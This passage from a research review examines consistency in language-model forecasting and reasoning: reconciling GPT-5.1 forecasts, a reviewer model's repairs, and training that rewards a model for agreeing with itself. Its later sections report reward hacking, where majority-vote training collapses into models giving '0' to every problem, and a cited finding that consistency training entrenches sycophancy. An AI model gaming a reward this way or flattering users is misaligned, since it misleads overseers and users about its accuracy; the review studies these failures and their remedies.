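Violations fell by 86% with the consistency penalty and 52% without it, but the penalty made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.70). The related questions made no detectable difference either. When the model was given ten runs of the same question instead of related questions, accuracy improved by 8.9%, which isn't significantly different from the improvement with the full method (p = 0.78).

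The reasons behind the forecasts mattered much more. The version without access to them was nearly as consistent as the full method but improved accuracy by only 2.7%. When two forecasts conflict, the reasons can show, for example, which one overlooked a recent poll, which the numbers alone can't.

Much of the improvement may come from removing noise. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score by 6.6%, and although the full method did better, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Averaging also cut consistency violations by about 40%, so noise seems to have made these forecasts both less accurate and less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of stock returns, by contrast, hardly varied between runs.

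Making forecasts perfectly consistent did little by itself to improve accuracy. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When GPT-5.1 received the list of relations and its original forecasts, but not the reasons for them, it produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were 4.0% worse than the originals.

Yuan and colleagues write that related questions, a consistency objective and the forecaster's reasons are all necessary for their gains in both accuracy and consistency. That is right for improving both at once, but for accuracy alone, their results support the need for only the reasons and the training.

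The table also illustrates Goodhart's law, since it shows how a score that ranks ordinary forecasters well can fail once some of them have targeted it. Among the seven versions that were not pushed towards consistency, the Spearman correlation between violations and Brier scores is 0.96. Adding the other four reduces it to about 0.2. All eleven versions start from forecasts by the same model, so we can't tell from these figures how strong the correlation would be among different models.

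### Why the guaranteed gain can miss the question that matters

For any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower total error however the questions resolve, but this guarantee doesn't extend to each individual forecast. The method of Yuan and colleagues uses related questions only to help answer the original one. An adjustment can reduce the total error by improving a poor forecast for a related question while worsening a good forecast for the original question.

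They give the example of a forecaster who says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, becomes five percentage points too high.

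For an event and its negation, we can calculate how the original question fares. Let *p* and *q* be the two forecasts and *o* the outcome of the event, coded 1 or 0. The second forecast implies a probability of 1 − *q* for the event, so the adjusted forecast is halfway between *p* and 1 − *q*. Its squared error is

$$\left(\frac{p+(1-q)}{2}-o\right)^2=\frac{(p-o)^2+(1-q-o)^2}{2}-\frac{(p+q-1)^2}{4}.$$

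The first term on the right is the average error of the two forecasts, and the second is the reduction in error from the adjustment, so the adjusted forecast always has a lower error than that average. But if the forecast for the negated question is much worse than the original forecast, the adjusted forecast may still have a higher error than the original.

This would have happened with GPT-5.1. Its Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the negated ones, for an average of 0.1641. The average squared violation was 0.0468, and adjusting each pair would have lowered the average Brier score by a quarter of that, or 0.0117, to about 0.1524. That is much better than the average before adjustment but slightly worse than the score on the original questions, so only the forecasts on the negated questions would have improved overall.

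Adjusting the full sets slightly improved forecasts on the original questions, presumably because the chains and rival outcomes provided better information. The trained model did far better because it could give more weight to the forecast with the better reasons. It improved the Brier score on the negated questions by 20%, to 0.1411, and also improved the score on the original questions.

### Do FutureSearch's repairs help because they add consistency?

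FutureSearch reports that its reviewing model, which revises forecasts that don't fit a shared view of the world, improved the accuracy of all nine agents. The reductions in Brier score ranged from 0.0003 for the agent built on Claude Opus 5 to 0.0031 for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5, and four of the nine were statistically significant. The nine improvements aren't independent, because the same model reviewed every agent's forecasts on the same questions.

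The gains are small but not trivial, since 0.003 is about the gap between the second and fourth most accurate agents. Among the forecasts the reviewer changed, the average gain was 0.0048.

The least consistent agents tended to improve the most in accuracy. The rank correlation between how far the reviewer moved an agent's forecasts and how much the agent's accuracy improved was about 0.8. FutureSearch concludes that a low consistency score identifies the agents with the most room for improvement.

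That conclusion is useful to anyone with access to the same reviewer, but it doesn't show that consistency caused the gains. A reviewer that simply forecasts better than the agents would also change and improve the worst agents' forecasts the most. The results for GPT-5.1 make this explanation more plausible, because a model that read ten runs of the same question improved accuracy almost as much as one that compared related questions.

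### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, but this requires knowing the correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, instead rewarded agreement among a model's own answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. They gave a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest, then updated the model to make rewarded responses more likely. They repeated this process with new problems.

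At first this worked well. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition mathematics problems that weren't in the training data. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's in all three cases. For two of the training sets, it matched the best result from training on the true answers.

A model can become more accurate without learning any new answers. Suppose it answers ten questions many times each. On seven, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, because that answer is right on seven of the ten questions. But on the other three, accuracy falls from 20% to zero.

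*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that, under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not the answer is right. In the example, a user could have got 70% without training by taking a majority vote. In practice, the model's majority votes also became somewhat more accurate when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

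On the third and hardest set, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose as quickly as it did in training on true answers for the first 400 to 600 steps. It peaked at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. The agreement reward jumped at the same time. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

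The collapse happens because the model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, so answering "0" to every problem earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this behaviour in a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. In one case, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because it had also answered 0 in all its other responses.

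Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such an obvious failure. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-7B with majority rewards and with true answers, using 2024 competition problems. Agreement rose much faster under the majority reward, but accuracy didn't rise correspondingly. An evaluator who monitored training by self-consistency would have thought the majority reward was working better than the true answers.

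### Can developers prevent the collapse?

The most direct remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop. They used about 170, or 1% of the training problems. Such a set is easy to get in mathematics, but a developer who trained for agreement because nobody knows the answers can't use this method.

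Two other remedies don't need the true answers. One is to collect the majority answers from the original model before training and never update them, so the model can't earn a reward by changing them. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy, though any mistakes in the original answers stay in the training data.

The other method is to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model agreed with itself most. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached a level comparable to training on all the problems using the true answers. The collapse probably comes sooner on hard problems because learning to give the same answer to everything is easier than learning to solve them.

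Developers can also make the agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. In tests on three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority rewards but stayed stable under this method, which ended with the highest accuracy. But a model that answers "0" to everything would also agree across rewordings, so the method makes this shortcut less likely without removing it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that safeguards reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

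All the training experiments described here used Qwen models on problems with short, definite answers, mostly in mathematics. Other models may collapse later or not at all. On questions about politics or history, a repeated misconception could be harder to notice than a long run of zeros.

### The case for training on consistency anyway

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency much more widely. They use the word broadly, to include agreement between a model's behaviour and its own descriptions of that behaviour. Their main argument is that in ordinary training each response is judged on its own, while some faults are visible only when responses are compared. For example, a model may praise an essay when the user seems proud of it and criticise it when the user seems doubtful. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but comparing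 them shows that the user's attitude changed the verdict.

They also argue that consistency is easier to specify than correctness. A developer may not know the right answer, but a language model can usually judge whether two answers contradict each other. Such comparisons could provide training material when developers are running short of new human-written text.

Their basic proposal is to add a consistency score to the usual training goal:

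$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{ordinary performance} + \lambda \times \text{consistency},$$

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is essential. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only for consistency could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself and never says anything useful. They also accept that consistency may come at the expense of other abilities, and that researchers don't yet know when it will.

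Consistency training can strengthen the faults it is supposed to remove. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which found that it can make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The paper defines consistency training as rewarding similar outputs without specifying what those outputs should be, which may explain the finding. A model that already flatters users in most situations could become consistent by flattering them in all situations.

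The system that reconciled GPT-5.1's forecasts used this combined approach, with separate penalties for inaccuracy and inconsistency. Adding the consistency penalty made the forecasts much more consistent but didn't improve accuracy or detectably harm it. The penalty is therefore worth including if people will use several forecasts together. For example, a company that plans around both the chance of a recession and the chance of no recession needs the two probabilities to add up to 100%, even if neither becomes more accurate.

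Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their guaranteed betting profit as a training penalty for whole sets of questions. Because this penalty is calculated exactly, a model couldn't lower it by exploiting the mistakes of another model that judges consistency. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for new checks that the first is likely to fail, which would make it harder to train for a fixed list. Neither proposal would stop a model from becoming perfectly consistent but confidently wrong, because only a penalty based on real outcomes would do that.
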